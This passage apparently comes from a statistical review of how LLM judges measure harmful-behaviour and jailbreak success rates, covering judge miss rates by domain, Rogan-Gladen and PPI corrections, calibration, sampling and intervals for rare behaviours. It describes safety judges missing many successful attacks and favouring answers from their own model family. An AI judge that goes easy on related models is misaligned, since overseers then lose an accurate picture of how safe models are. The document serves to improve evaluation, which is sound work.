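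| Domain | Successes that the judge missed | Failures that it falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11%) | 0 of 92 (0%) |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (27%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (23%) | 2 of 91 (2.2%) |
| All | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 8 of 354 (2.3%) |

The error rates seem to differ by topic, but the counts are small. Chance alone would produce differences in the miss rate this large about one time in ten. The false flags suggest a difference more strongly, since five of the eight came from the chemical domain.

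Differences in the judge's error rate between topics could affect the leaderboard's conclusions. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if the judge marks it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that works every time would score only about 67% and would not count as universal. Random search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain except biology. Missed successes could explain part of this result, although the models may be safer in biology, and the judge may miss fewer successes when a jailbreak works very well.

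The evidence is more favourable to a shared correction between models. The judge missed 24.7% of successful attacks against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% against Grok 4.3, with false-positive rates of 4.6% and 3.0%. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge errors do not affect the comparison of models. However, the samples from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks after the final review, so they cannot be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. These data do not show whether the judge would recognise the rare failures of a well-defended model as reliably as the common failures of a weak one.

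The 23.6% also depends on how the team chose completions for labelling. For Gemini and Grok, they sampled about equal numbers of completions that the judge had flagged and had not flagged. People confirmed 97% of the flagged completions as successes and found successes in 28% of the unflagged ones. If those shares held in a run where the judge flagged only 10% of completions, the true success rate would be about 35% and the judge would have missed 72% of the successes. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the published error rates would return about 10%. Evaluators can avoid this error by weighting the labels to account for how they sampled the completions.

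The final figures also come from a review that could only make the judge look better. The first round of labels gave a false-positive rate of 2.9% and a miss rate of 28.5%. Reviewers who saw neither verdict then relabelled the 84 completions on which the judge and the first annotator disagreed, and agreed with the judge on 18 of them. They didn't relabel the 516 completions on which the judge and the annotator agreed, though both may have been wrong on some of these.

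### The same completions, and the same judge

Error rates differ much more between judges than they did between Gemini and Grok. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on 596 completions from the validation set of HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labelled each completion, and the majority found about 270 of them harmful, or 45%. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier. The others were small general-purpose language models with a short grading instruction. Gao reports precision, which is the share of flagged completions that are harmful, along with sensitivity (under its other name, recall) and accuracy. The specificities and flagged rates below follow from those figures:

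| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 84% | 0.81 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 87% | 0.52 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 99% | 0.16 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 99% | 0.05 | 3% |

The measured success rate on the same completions ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. These general-purpose judges are small and old, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the table is weak evidence of how well a leading model would do. But it shows that evaluators need new error rates whenever they change the judge, and that a judge can have high precision and still miss nearly all positive cases.

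The study by Wan and colleagues also includes the HarmBench classifier, which allows a rough check of whether its error rates carry over between datasets. On the study's Llama responses, the classifier had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 99.4%, compared with 97% and 84% in Gao's data. It flagged 3.2% of these responses. Correcting that rate with the error rates from Gao's data gives −16%, while people found a rate of 4.6%.

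Different labelling rules and classifier versions may explain part of the gap. The Llama responses probably also included many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But evaluators who take a judge's error rates from a published validation study face all of these differences at once.

Many evaluators report only a single measure of agreement, which isn't enough to correct a rate. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with human labels on 500 completions from five models that accept speech as input, and reported a Cohen's κ of 0.811 and a systematic conservative bias in the judge's errors. If half of the completions are harmful, a κ of 0.81 is consistent with a judge that has 81% sensitivity and 100% specificity, but also with one that has 100% sensitivity and 81% specificity. On a model with a true rate of 5%, the first judge would flag about 4% of completions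 and the second about 23%. Pooling κ over five models also hides any differences in the judge's errors between them.

### An audit of flagged completions only

*A Coin Flip for Safety* makes the strongest claim that error rates do not carry over. The study attacked four open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba with five methods, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People rated the outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The study then compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges. On a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pair of model and attack, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model. On outputs from unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model.

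The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, which reverses the percentages. The paper also reports that outputs became less common as the harm rating rose, so the counts are probably right and about 22% of the labelled outputs were harmful.

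People labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. The team did this to reduce labelling, since most attacks fail and most unflagged outputs would be obvious refusals. But this means StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless output in the data, and similar judges are likely to wrongly flag these outputs too.

A judge with good overall error rates can look close to useless on such a sample. Suppose two judges each falsely flag 380 of 9,500 harmless completions, a specificity of 96%, and that 240 of these are the same completions. If people label only what the first judge flagged, the second judge correctly clears 140 of the 380 harmless completions, so its measured specificity is 37%. With a sensitivity of 80%, it would be right 58% of the time on a sample in which half the completions are harmful. That is within the range the audit found, but over all completions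 this judge has a J of 0.76, the same as the judge in the running example.

The paper's own results are good evidence for the assumption that several judges fail on the same difficult outputs. On outputs that all the other judges got wrong, a judge's accuracy typically fell from a little over 50% to 30% or less. But the audit doesn't measure the sensitivity and specificity that a Rogan-Gladen correction needs, and the differences it found between models and attacks could partly reflect which outputs StrongREJECT let through.

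To correct attack success rates, the team multiplies the flagged rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest raw success rate to last place. Gao recommends the same correction for judges that flag too much. The product is

p × precision = θ·q1,

which is the share of completions that are harmful and that the judge caught. It removes the false flags but leaves out every missed case. In the example, 7.8% × 20/39 is 4.0%, one point below the true rate of 5%. Qwen2.5-7B's 8% would become slightly less than 8%, when people found 45%, and Gao notes that the correction does not help with judges that miss many harmful completions. The audit has no labels for unflagged outputs, so it can't show whether judges miss more successes from some attacks than from others. If they do, the corrected ranking of attacks could be wrong as well.

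Precision also carries over poorly between settings, because it depends on the behavior rate. Even with fixed error rates, the judge in the example has a precision of 17% at a true rate of 1%, 51% at 5% and 93% at 40%.

The team also proposes limiting evaluations to requests that judges assess accurately. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy on the audit's data from the mid-50s to 70%. This makes the measurement more reliable but changes what is measured, because a model may behave differently on the requests that are hard to judge.

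### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Evaluators are most tempted to reuse a calibration set when comparing two models to see which is better, the case Fiedler studies. PPI++ still needs the assumption of fixed error rates here, because with shared calibration it is right on average only when it equals the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which relies on that assumption.

For the difference between two models, A and B, the specificity drops out of the Rogan-Gladen formula:

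θ(A) − θ(B) = [ p(A) − p(B) ] / J.

Correcting both models' rates with the same estimates of judge error enlarges the difference between them without changing their order. This restores the true size of the gap if the judge ranked the models correctly, but increases the error if it ranked them wrongly.

Fiedler found such a case in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges saw a model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether it led to the correct answer, so "positive" here means correct. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. With shared calibration, the labels came only from Qwen. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the methods estimated Gemma's lead as follows:

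| Method | Gemma's lead in accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | |
| Naive | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's. It also often accepted wrong answers from both models, so J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The naive comparison ranked the weaker model higher, and dividing by Qwen's J more than doubled the error.

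PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead threefold, and its interval excludes the true value. Doubling the number of labels gave nearly the same estimate, +14.2, with an even narrower interval. The likely cause is an unlucky split between calibration and test questions. The widths of Fiedler's intervals for sensitivity and specificity imply that Gemma got about 81% of the calibration questions right and Qwen about 68%, compared with 77% and 72% on the test questions. With such a weak judge, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so its estimate reproduces the gap in those labels. PPI++ also overestimated the lead with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, but both judges used the same split, so the second result is not independent evidence against the method.

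### Checking before sharing

Fiedler proposes that evaluators report J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A small J is a sign that corrected estimates will be unstable, and a ΔJ clearly different from zero is a reason not to use one calibration for both models. In simulations with a J of 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other, the shared correction eventually became more biased than the naive comparison, and its intervals had lower coverage.

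On biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which was a clear warning against shared calibration. On mathematics, there was no clear warning, because the interval for ΔJ included zero for both judges. The models were practically tied on mathematics, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other, and neither interval included zero. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for shared calibration.

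Fiedler's bias formula shows that ΔJ can also miss bias when a judge is more lenient towards one model. Such a judge accepts more of that model's correct answers and more of its wrong ones, so its sensitivity rises and its specificity falls. These changes cancel in J but add up in the bias. Mistral Large showed roughly this pattern on engineering questions. It accepted 71% of Gemma's correct answers and 65% of Qwen's, and rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but shared calibration turned a true lead of 1.2 points into an estimated lead of 20.8. The interval for the difference in specificity excluded zero, so evaluators should compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

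This check can require more human labels than it saves. In the running example, a specificity of 94% instead of 96% shifts the corrected rate by 2.5 points. For that two-point difference in specificity to be twice its standard error, an evaluator would need about 950 human-labelled harmless completions from each model. With that many labels, PPI++ or the human labels alone would already give a good estimate of each model's rate. Fiedler replies that evaluators can share calibration in later tests once they have established that a judge is stable for a particular set of models. This helps with repeated tests of the same models, but the stability finding would not cover a newly released model.

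### Judges that favor their own model family

Judges may be systematically lenient towards models related to them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine language models answer 596 prompts and then grade all 5,364 answers. Three people also rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A judge might score its own answers highly because they are good, so the team used a regression to predict the judge's score from the human score, with one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from related models.

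GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers compared with the human ratings. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on whether they were faithful to the source text. Most of these patterns persisted when the team controlled for answer length, removed the weakest models or replaced the human ratings with those of unrelated judges. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gap of 0.02 in average scores was about as large as the measured self-preference.

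Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied older models and left out potentially harmful prompts, so their results don't show that judges mark harmful answers from related models as harmless. If a judge did, shared calibration would make those models look safer than they are. If the judge in the example caught only 70% of harmful completions from its own family and cleared 97% of harmless ones, a related model with a true rate of 5% would have a flagged rate of 6.4%. Correcting this with error rates from unrelated models would give an estimate of 3.1%.

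FAR.AI's leaderboard used a GPT model to grade other GPT models. The 100 labelled completions from GPT-5.5 cannot show whether the judge was lenient, because they contained no successful attacks for it to miss.

### Separate error rates for each group

If evaluators know what makes a judge's error rates vary, they can divide the completions into groups, or strata, and correct each one separately. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features such as response length. The overall estimate is the average of the corrected rates, weighted by each stratum's share of the completions under test:

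θ = Σ w(g) × [ p(g) + q0(g) − 1 ] / J(g),

where g stands for the stratum and w(g) for its share. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a similar division for PPI, by the quality being graded and by whether the model belongs to the judge's family. PPI then subtracts the average error within each stratum. This protects it against a change in the mix of strata, but not against a change in the behavior rate inside one of them.

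The leaderboard's error rates show why stratifying by domain can matter. If a model had a true rate of 2% on both chemical and cyber requests, the judge's error rates in each domain would lead it to flag 9.1% of the chemical completions and 1.8% of the cyber ones. Correcting both figures with the overall error rates would give 9.1% for chemical requests and −0.7% for cyber requests. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model has a serious problem with chemistry, because the whole difference between the two estimates comes from the judge's errors.

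Using the chemical domain's own error rates would remove this bias, but those rates are uncertain. The false-positive rate of 7.6% is based on five errors and has a 95% interval of 3.3% to 16.5%. As the false-positive rate rises across that interval, the corrected chemical rate falls from about 7% to −12%. Dividing the 500 labels in the running example into five equal strata would leave about five harmful completions in each, too few to measure sensitivity.

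Strata also help only with differences that evaluators have anticipated and labelled. If a new attack produces completions unlike any in the calibration set, no existing stratum will have the right error rates for them. Evaluators will then have to label some of the new completions before they can correct the estimated behavior rate.

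## Which method is more precise when the behavior is rare, and which completions to label

Once people have labelled a random sample of the completions under test, all the corrections are valid in large samples, so evaluators can choose between them on precision. A judge adds thousands of cheap labels, but these can add little precision when a behavior is rare, and many behaviors that safety evaluations measure occur in at most a few percent of completions.

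### Standard errors in the running example

The variance formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for 500 human labels and 9,500 judge-only completions. The last column is for a better judge than the one in the example.

| Estimate | Judge in the example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.96) | Better judge (0.95 and 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.31 | 0.58 |
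| PPI | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| PPI++ | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Every correction is clearly worth using with the better judge, and the choice between them matters little. But with the judge in the example, Rogan-Gladen and PPI are both less precise than ignoring the judge.

This follows from the counts in the calibration set. The human-only estimate is uncertain because a random set of 500 completions contains 25 harmful ones, give or take about 5. PPI replaces this uncertainty with uncertainty about the judge's errors, but the judge makes 24 errors in this set, and their net effect also varies by about 5. The judge-only set adds a little more noise. Rogan-Gladen is affected by much the same errors and magnifies their effect by dividing by J.

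Most of the 24 errors are false flags. If the judge never missed a harmful completion but still falsely flagged 4% of the harmless ones, PPI's standard error would fall only from 1.01 to 0.90 points. If it made no false flags but still missed as many harmful completions, the standard error would fall to 0.49 points.

As a behavior becomes rarer, there are fewer harmful completions to miss, but the number of false flags barely changes. The same judge and the same set sizes give these standard errors at other true rates:

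| True behavior rate | Human-only | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 1% | 0.44 | 1.21 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.14 |

When the behavior rate is 20%, all three corrections are more precise than the human labels alone. At 0.1%, PPI's standard error is nine times the rate itself. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge almost no weight, which makes its estimate nearly the same as the human-only one.

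### How many human labels a judge saves

With unlimited judge labels, PPI++ multiplies the value of the human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), the limit that Dorner and colleagues derived. For yes/no labels, the squared correlation is

ρ² = θ(1 − θ)J² / [ p(1 − p) ].

In the example, ρ² is 0.38, so the factor is about 1.6. The better judge has a ρ² of 0.78 and a factor of about 4.6. With 9,500 judge-only completions, that factor drops to 3.9.

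When a behavior is rare and the judge's specificity is high, ρ² is roughly the judge's precision times its sensitivity. At a true rate of 1%, only 17% of the example judge's flags are correct, so ρ² falls to 0.13 and the factor to 1.14. At 0.1%, the factor is 1.01. Even the better judge has a factor of only 1.9 at 1% and 1.1 at 0.1%.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this relationship into a planning rule. Evaluators first calculate n*, the number of human labels they would need without a judge. However many judge labels they add, they still need at least n*(1 − ρ²) human labels. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60, and 65 are enough with 2,000 judge labels. By the same formula, 315 human labels and 10,000 judged completions would match the precision of 500 human labels alone in the running example. At a true rate of 1%, it would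 take more than 430 human labels.

To apply the rule, an evaluator needs a value for ρ² before the study starts, usually from a pilot or an earlier test of the judge. If Kim's evaluator had planned for 0.7 and the true value was 0.38, the 65 human labels would give the precision of about 100 labels instead of 200. An evaluator who takes ρ² from a test set with many harmful completions and then measures a rare behavior is likely to overestimate ρ² in this way.

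The same problem affects general advice about how good a judge should be. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.60 at a true rate of 20%, 0.38 at 5% and 0.13 at 1%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would meet the recommendation on an unsafe model but fall below the 0.2 threshold on a safe one.

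### A behavior that occurs once in a thousand completions

If 10 of the 10,000 completions are harmful (0.1%), the judge in the example would flag 8 of them and about 400 harmless ones.

A random sample of 500 completions would contain no harmful ones about 61% of the time. The human-only estimate would then be zero. PPI++ would also return zero, because with no harmful completions in the calibration set, the human and judge labels have zero covariance, which makes λ zero. Its usual standard error would be zero too, giving an interval from 0% to 0%. Rogan-Gladen could not be applied, because the sample would contain no harmful completions from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. PPI would return the difference between two flagged rates, each about 4%, and this difference would be nearly all noise and often negative.

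The standard error falls slowly as evaluators add human labels. Evaluators would need about 16 harmful completions in the sample to bring it down to a quarter of the rate, which takes about 16,000 random labels. Using the judge would halve the number of labels needed if ρ² were 0.5. With a sensitivity of 80%, that requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 25 for the judge in the example.

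### Small calibration sets

The standard errors for PPI++ leave out the variance added by estimating λ from the same human labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive this added variance exactly for a version called cross-fitting. Cross-fitting estimates λ on one half of the human labels, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

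The threshold for normally distributed data suggests that, with the judge in the example and a true rate of 1%, cross-fitted PPI++ would beat the human-only estimate with just over 20 human labels. For yes/no labels, the general formula of Mani and colleagues gives a very different answer. With unlimited judge labels, the number of human labels at which cross-fitted PPI++ starts to help with this judge is:

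| True behavior rate | Human labels needed before PPI++ helps | Harmful completions expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 65 | 3 |
| 1% | about 290 | 3 |
| 0.1% | about 2,600 | 3 |

For this judge, the number of harmful completions in the labeled sample matters more than the total number of labels. With fewer than about three harmful completions, errors in estimating λ cancel the benefit of using the judge. With 500 labels and a harm rate of 1%, PPI++ would reduce the variance by about 5%, compared with 13% if λ were known.

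Estimating λ without splitting the labels often reduces the error but makes the confidence interval too narrow. The usual formula is based on λ being known, and its interval is always narrower than the one from the human labels alone, even when the true uncertainty is greater. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with predictions that correlated at 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 labels, the interval contained the true value 87% of the time.

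Arawjo also finds PPI++ unreliable with 15 to 50 human labels and proposes a different remedy. The method resamples the labelled set 800 times and records how often λ is 0.5 or more. It then pulls the estimated λ towards that share, more strongly when there are fewer labels, and widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ. In Arawjo's simulations, this kept the rate of false positive findings close to its target without losing the benefit of a good judge.

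Based on these simulations, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per model or condition. The accompanying software, evalstats, gives no results with fewer than 15. But the simulations of judge correction for yes/no data mostly used a true rate of 50%, where 30 labels include about 15 of each kind. At a rate of 1%, a set of 30 has no harmful completions three times in four, so the recommendation doesn't apply to rare behaviors.

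### Choosing how many harmful and harmless completions to label

Evaluators may be able to do better than a random sample. Lee and colleagues propose dividing the calibration set between harmful and harmless completions in a way that makes the Rogan-Gladen interval as short as possible. For an accurate judge, they find that the best division is approximately

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[ (1 − q0) / (1 − q1) ].

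Evaluators label more completions of the kind on which the judge makes more mistakes, and of the kind that is more common. Since q0 and q1 are unknown at first, evaluators label a small pilot set, for example ten of each kind, and use the judge's error rates on it to decide how to divide the labels. In a simulation with 200 calibration labels, this gave shorter intervals than dividing them equally.

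In the running example, the formula gives about 5 harmless completions for each harmful one, or 417 and 83. The standard error would be about 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for an equal split. A random sample, with 475 harmless and 25 harmful completions, also gives about 1.3 because it already contains mostly harmless completions, which determine the false-positive rate that causes most of the uncertainty. For rare behaviors, the formula mainly helps evaluators avoid labelling too many harmful completions.

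Evaluators also can't tell which completions are harmful until people label them. At a true rate of 5%, they would have to label about 1,660 random completions to find 83 harmful ones. Finding even ten, as in the pilot, would take about 200 labels, or 10,000 if the true rate were 0.1%. Searching only flagged completions would be much faster, since half of them are harmful, but it would exclude every harmful completion the judge missed, so the judge's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

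An evaluator could instead use harmful completions from earlier tests. The Rogan-Gladen correction works with these only if the judge is equally likely to flag harmful completions from the earlier and current tests.

### Labelling more of the flagged completions

Evaluators already have the judge's labels, so they can use them to choose which completions humans label. In the example, about half of the flagged completions are harmful, compared with about 1% of the unflagged ones. A human label therefore removes much more uncertainty on a flagged completion than on an unflagged one.

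A standard rule in survey sampling is to give each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation within it. The standard deviation is about 0.50 among flagged completions and 0.10 among unflagged ones. With a budget of 500, the rule assigns 150 labels to flagged completions and 350 to unflagged ones. The expected results are:

| Group | Completions | Human labels | Chance of being labelled | Harmful found | Weight of each | Estimated harmful |
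|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 818 | 150 | 18.3% | 77 | 5.5 | 420 |
| Unflagged | 9,182 | 350 | 3.8% | 4 | 26.2 | 105 |

Each labelled completion's weight is one divided by its chance of being labelled. Without weights, the estimated harmful rate would be 81 of 500, or 16%. With them, it is 525 of 10,000, or 5.2%. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.78 for PPI++ with a random sample. Evaluators would need about 1,200 random human labels to get the same precision without a judge.

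Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the four misses among the unflagged completions. Each stands for 26 completions, so finding six instead of four would raise the estimate by half a percentage point. Labelling fewer unflagged completions would increase this uncertainty.

Labeling only flagged completions can't establish the overall rate of harmful completions, even though most of them are flagged, because it doesn't show how many the judge missed. If evaluators used all 500 labels on flagged completions, they would find about 256 harmful ones. They could then estimate that about 4.2% of all completions are both harmful and flagged, with an interval from roughly 3.8% to 4.6%. But the same labels would be just as likely if the judge caught 80% of harmful completions, for a true rate of 5.2%, or 40%, for a true rate of 10.5%. Labeling more flagged completions would narrow the interval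 but wouldn't show which true rate is correct.

When a behavior is very rare, labelling flagged completions is better for finding cases, but labelling a random sample is better for showing that there are few of them. At a rate of 0.1%, people could read all 408 flagged completions and find the eight harmful ones. This would prove that the behavior occurs, which a random sample of 500 usually would not. Suppose the evaluators then used their remaining 92 labels on unflagged completions and found nothing harmful. As many as 3% of the unflagged completions could still be harmful, so the upper limit on the overall rate would also be about 3%. A random sample of 500 with nothing harmful in it gives an upper limit of 0.6%.

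### Letting costs and confidence decide

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to judges that return scores and to budgets that cover both kinds of label. Its estimate starts from the judge's score for each completion. If a person has also labelled the completion, the method adds the human label minus the judge's score, divided by the probability that the completion was chosen for human labelling. The estimate is unbiased as long as every completion's probability is above zero.

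They first calculate the best probability when it is the same for every completion. Let V be the variance of the human labels, θ(1 − θ), and E the judge's mean squared error. If E is sufficiently below V, the best share to label is

√[ (cost of a judge label / cost of a human label) × E / (V − E) ].

Otherwise, evaluators should have people label everything they sample. In the example, E is the disagreement rate of 0.048 and V is 0.0475, so under the rule evaluators should not use the judge. Replacing each flag with 51%, the chance that a flagged completion is harmful, and each non-flag with 1% lowers E to 0.029. If a judge label costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the best share for people to label is then about 13%. For the better judge with its original yes/no labels, the best share is about 6%.

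When the probability that people label a completion can vary, it should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that completion. People label every completion whose expected squared error exceeds a threshold. The gain over a constant probability depends on how unevenly the errors are spread across completions. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the gain is more limited for yes/no labels, because there are few difficult completions to single out when the judge rarely makes mistakes.

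They tested their method on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of 5 points, it needed about 40% of the budget that expensive labels alone required. However, the expensive labels came from repeated verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, and the cheap judge was a small model that the team had trained to predict those verdicts. They had also set the labelling probabilities using comparisons between other models, and the gains were smaller when they used the first 200 completions of the test itself instead. At a behavior rate of 0.1%, 200 completions would contain no harmful ones about four times in five, so they usually couldn't be used to find where the judge misses harm.

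### Whether the extra machinery pays off

A simpler way to use the scores is to group the completions into strata by score, label the same share of each stratum at random, and average the human labels, weighting each stratum by its size. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) adds a PPI correction inside each stratum. If the judge gives only yes or no and the strata are "flagged" and "unflagged", the correction has no effect, because every completion in a stratum has the same judge label. In the example, the stratified average then has the same standard error as PPI++, 0.78 points.

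*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* measured how much the correction adds when judges give finer scores. It used three datasets of human preferences between answers and revealed each human label only when a method selected that item for labeling. With ten strata and labels for a quarter of the items, the best correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%. The correction reduced the error more when the strata were coarser.

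Giving some strata a larger share of the labels produced bigger gains on some datasets, but it increased the error when the judge was confident and wrong. In the running example, the judge might put the chance of harm in an unflagged completion at 1 in 10,000, when it is really about 1 in 100. If the evaluators relied on that estimate, the survey rule would assign 408 labels to flagged completions and 92 to unflagged ones. The standard error would be 1.02 points, slightly higher than if they had ignored the judge.

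Learning the best allocation from a pilot had mixed results. On a separate dataset of 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version reduced the error for 17 systems compared with an allocation based on scores alone, but on the preference data it helped in only one of eight configurations. Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate also lowered the coverage of the ordinary 95% confidence intervals on the question-answering data to between 88% and 94%. The study recommends starting with proportional sampling, which labels the same fraction of every stratum, and a plain weighted average. However, its outcomes were not rare. In the running example, proportional sampling gives only 41 of 500 labels to flagged completions, so moderately oversampling them is more attractive, provided that the evaluators still label several hundred unflagged completions.

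Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains from varying the labelling share between strata. If ρ² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, the best allocation saves up to 12.9% of the human labels. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, it saves about 2%. But Kim's formula assumes that human labels vary equally in both strata, as they might if the strata were two topics. Human labels vary by very different amounts in flagged and unflagged completions, so the saving in the running example is larger, at about 36%.

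### Intervals when few or no harmful completions turn up

The familiar interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, called the Wald interval, fails at low rates. Arawjo simulated yes/no data with true rates from 2% to 98% and samples of up to 100. In the worst case, the coverage of each nominal 95% interval was:

| Interval | Worst coverage |
|---|---|
| Wald | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 89% |
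| Wilson | 91% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 95% |

The Wald interval shrinks to a single point when a sample contains no positives, and at a rate of 2% most samples of 15 contain none. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, did not help because every resample of an all-negative sample is also all negative. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact binomial interval for human labels alone, and it is usually somewhat wider than necessary. Arawjo prefers the Wilson interval, whose coverage is closer to 95% on average.

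For 500 random human labels, the intervals are:

| Harmful completions found | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.76% | 0% to 0.74% |
| 1 | −0.19% to 0.59% | 0.04% to 1.12% | 0.01% to 1.11% |
| 5 | 0.13% to 1.87% | 0.43% to 2.32% | 0.33% to 2.32% |

The corrected estimates have no equally simple guarantee, even with the Lang and Reiczigel adjustment. PPI and PPI++ intervals can become far too narrow when the judge and the human labellers agree on every completion, because the calibration set then contains no judge errors for estimating the uncertainty. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary completions, one false flag and one miss, and disclosing them. With 500 labels, this adds about 0.28 percentage points to the standard error, which is large compared with a rate of 0.1%. When the calibration set contains only a few harmful completions,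 the exact human-only interval is the safer main result.

If people find no harmful completions, evaluators should report the number of completions labelled and an upper limit on the rate, rather than a rate of 0%. If the true rate is θ, the chance of finding nothing in m independent completions is (1 − θ)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper limit of about 3/m, known as the rule of three. For 500 labels the limit is 0.6%, slightly lower than the 0.74% in the table because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. A limit of 0.1% takes 3,000 labelled completions, none of them harmful.

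A judge can lower this limit if evaluators know something about its sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags about 400 of 10,000 completions, and people check all of the flagged ones and find none harmful. The share of completions that are both harmful and flagged is then below about 0.03%. Dividing by a sensitivity of 80% puts the behavior rate below about 0.04%. Reaching that limit without the judge would take about 8,000 human labels. If the judge flags only 30% of harmful completions, the limit is 0.1%. Checking the flagged completions can't show which sensitivity is right, so the report should state the assumed value and its source.

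## When judge errors cluster by prompt

The standard errors so far ignore prompt clustering, the tendency of completions from one prompt to resemble each other in behavior and in how the judge misclassifies them. The 10,000 completions in the running example come from only 500 prompts, 20 from each. If a request for a crime story produces 20 harmless stories, a judge that mistakes one for real instructions will probably make the same mistake on most of the others. The usual formulas for Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ then count nearly the same evidence up to 20 times, so their intervals are too narrow.

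### What 20 completions from one prompt are worth

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar completions from the same prompt are. For a yes/no label, it is the variance of the rate between prompts divided by the total variance, θ(1 − θ). The ICC is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt gives the same result every time. Suppose 75 of the 500 prompts produce harmful help one time in three and the other 425 never do. The overall rate is 5%, the variance between prompts is 0.0142 and the total variance is 0.0475, so the ICC is 0.3.

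With k completions per prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)·ICC.

The design effect includes k − 1 because each completion is correlated with the k − 1 others from its prompt. Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent completions that would be equally informative. With 20 completions per prompt and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The effective sample size is then about 1,490 for the 10,000 completions, and about 75 for 500 human labels that cover every completion on 25 prompts. Even if people labelled all 10,000 completions perfectly, the standard error would be 0.56 percentage points, while the simple formula gives 0.22.

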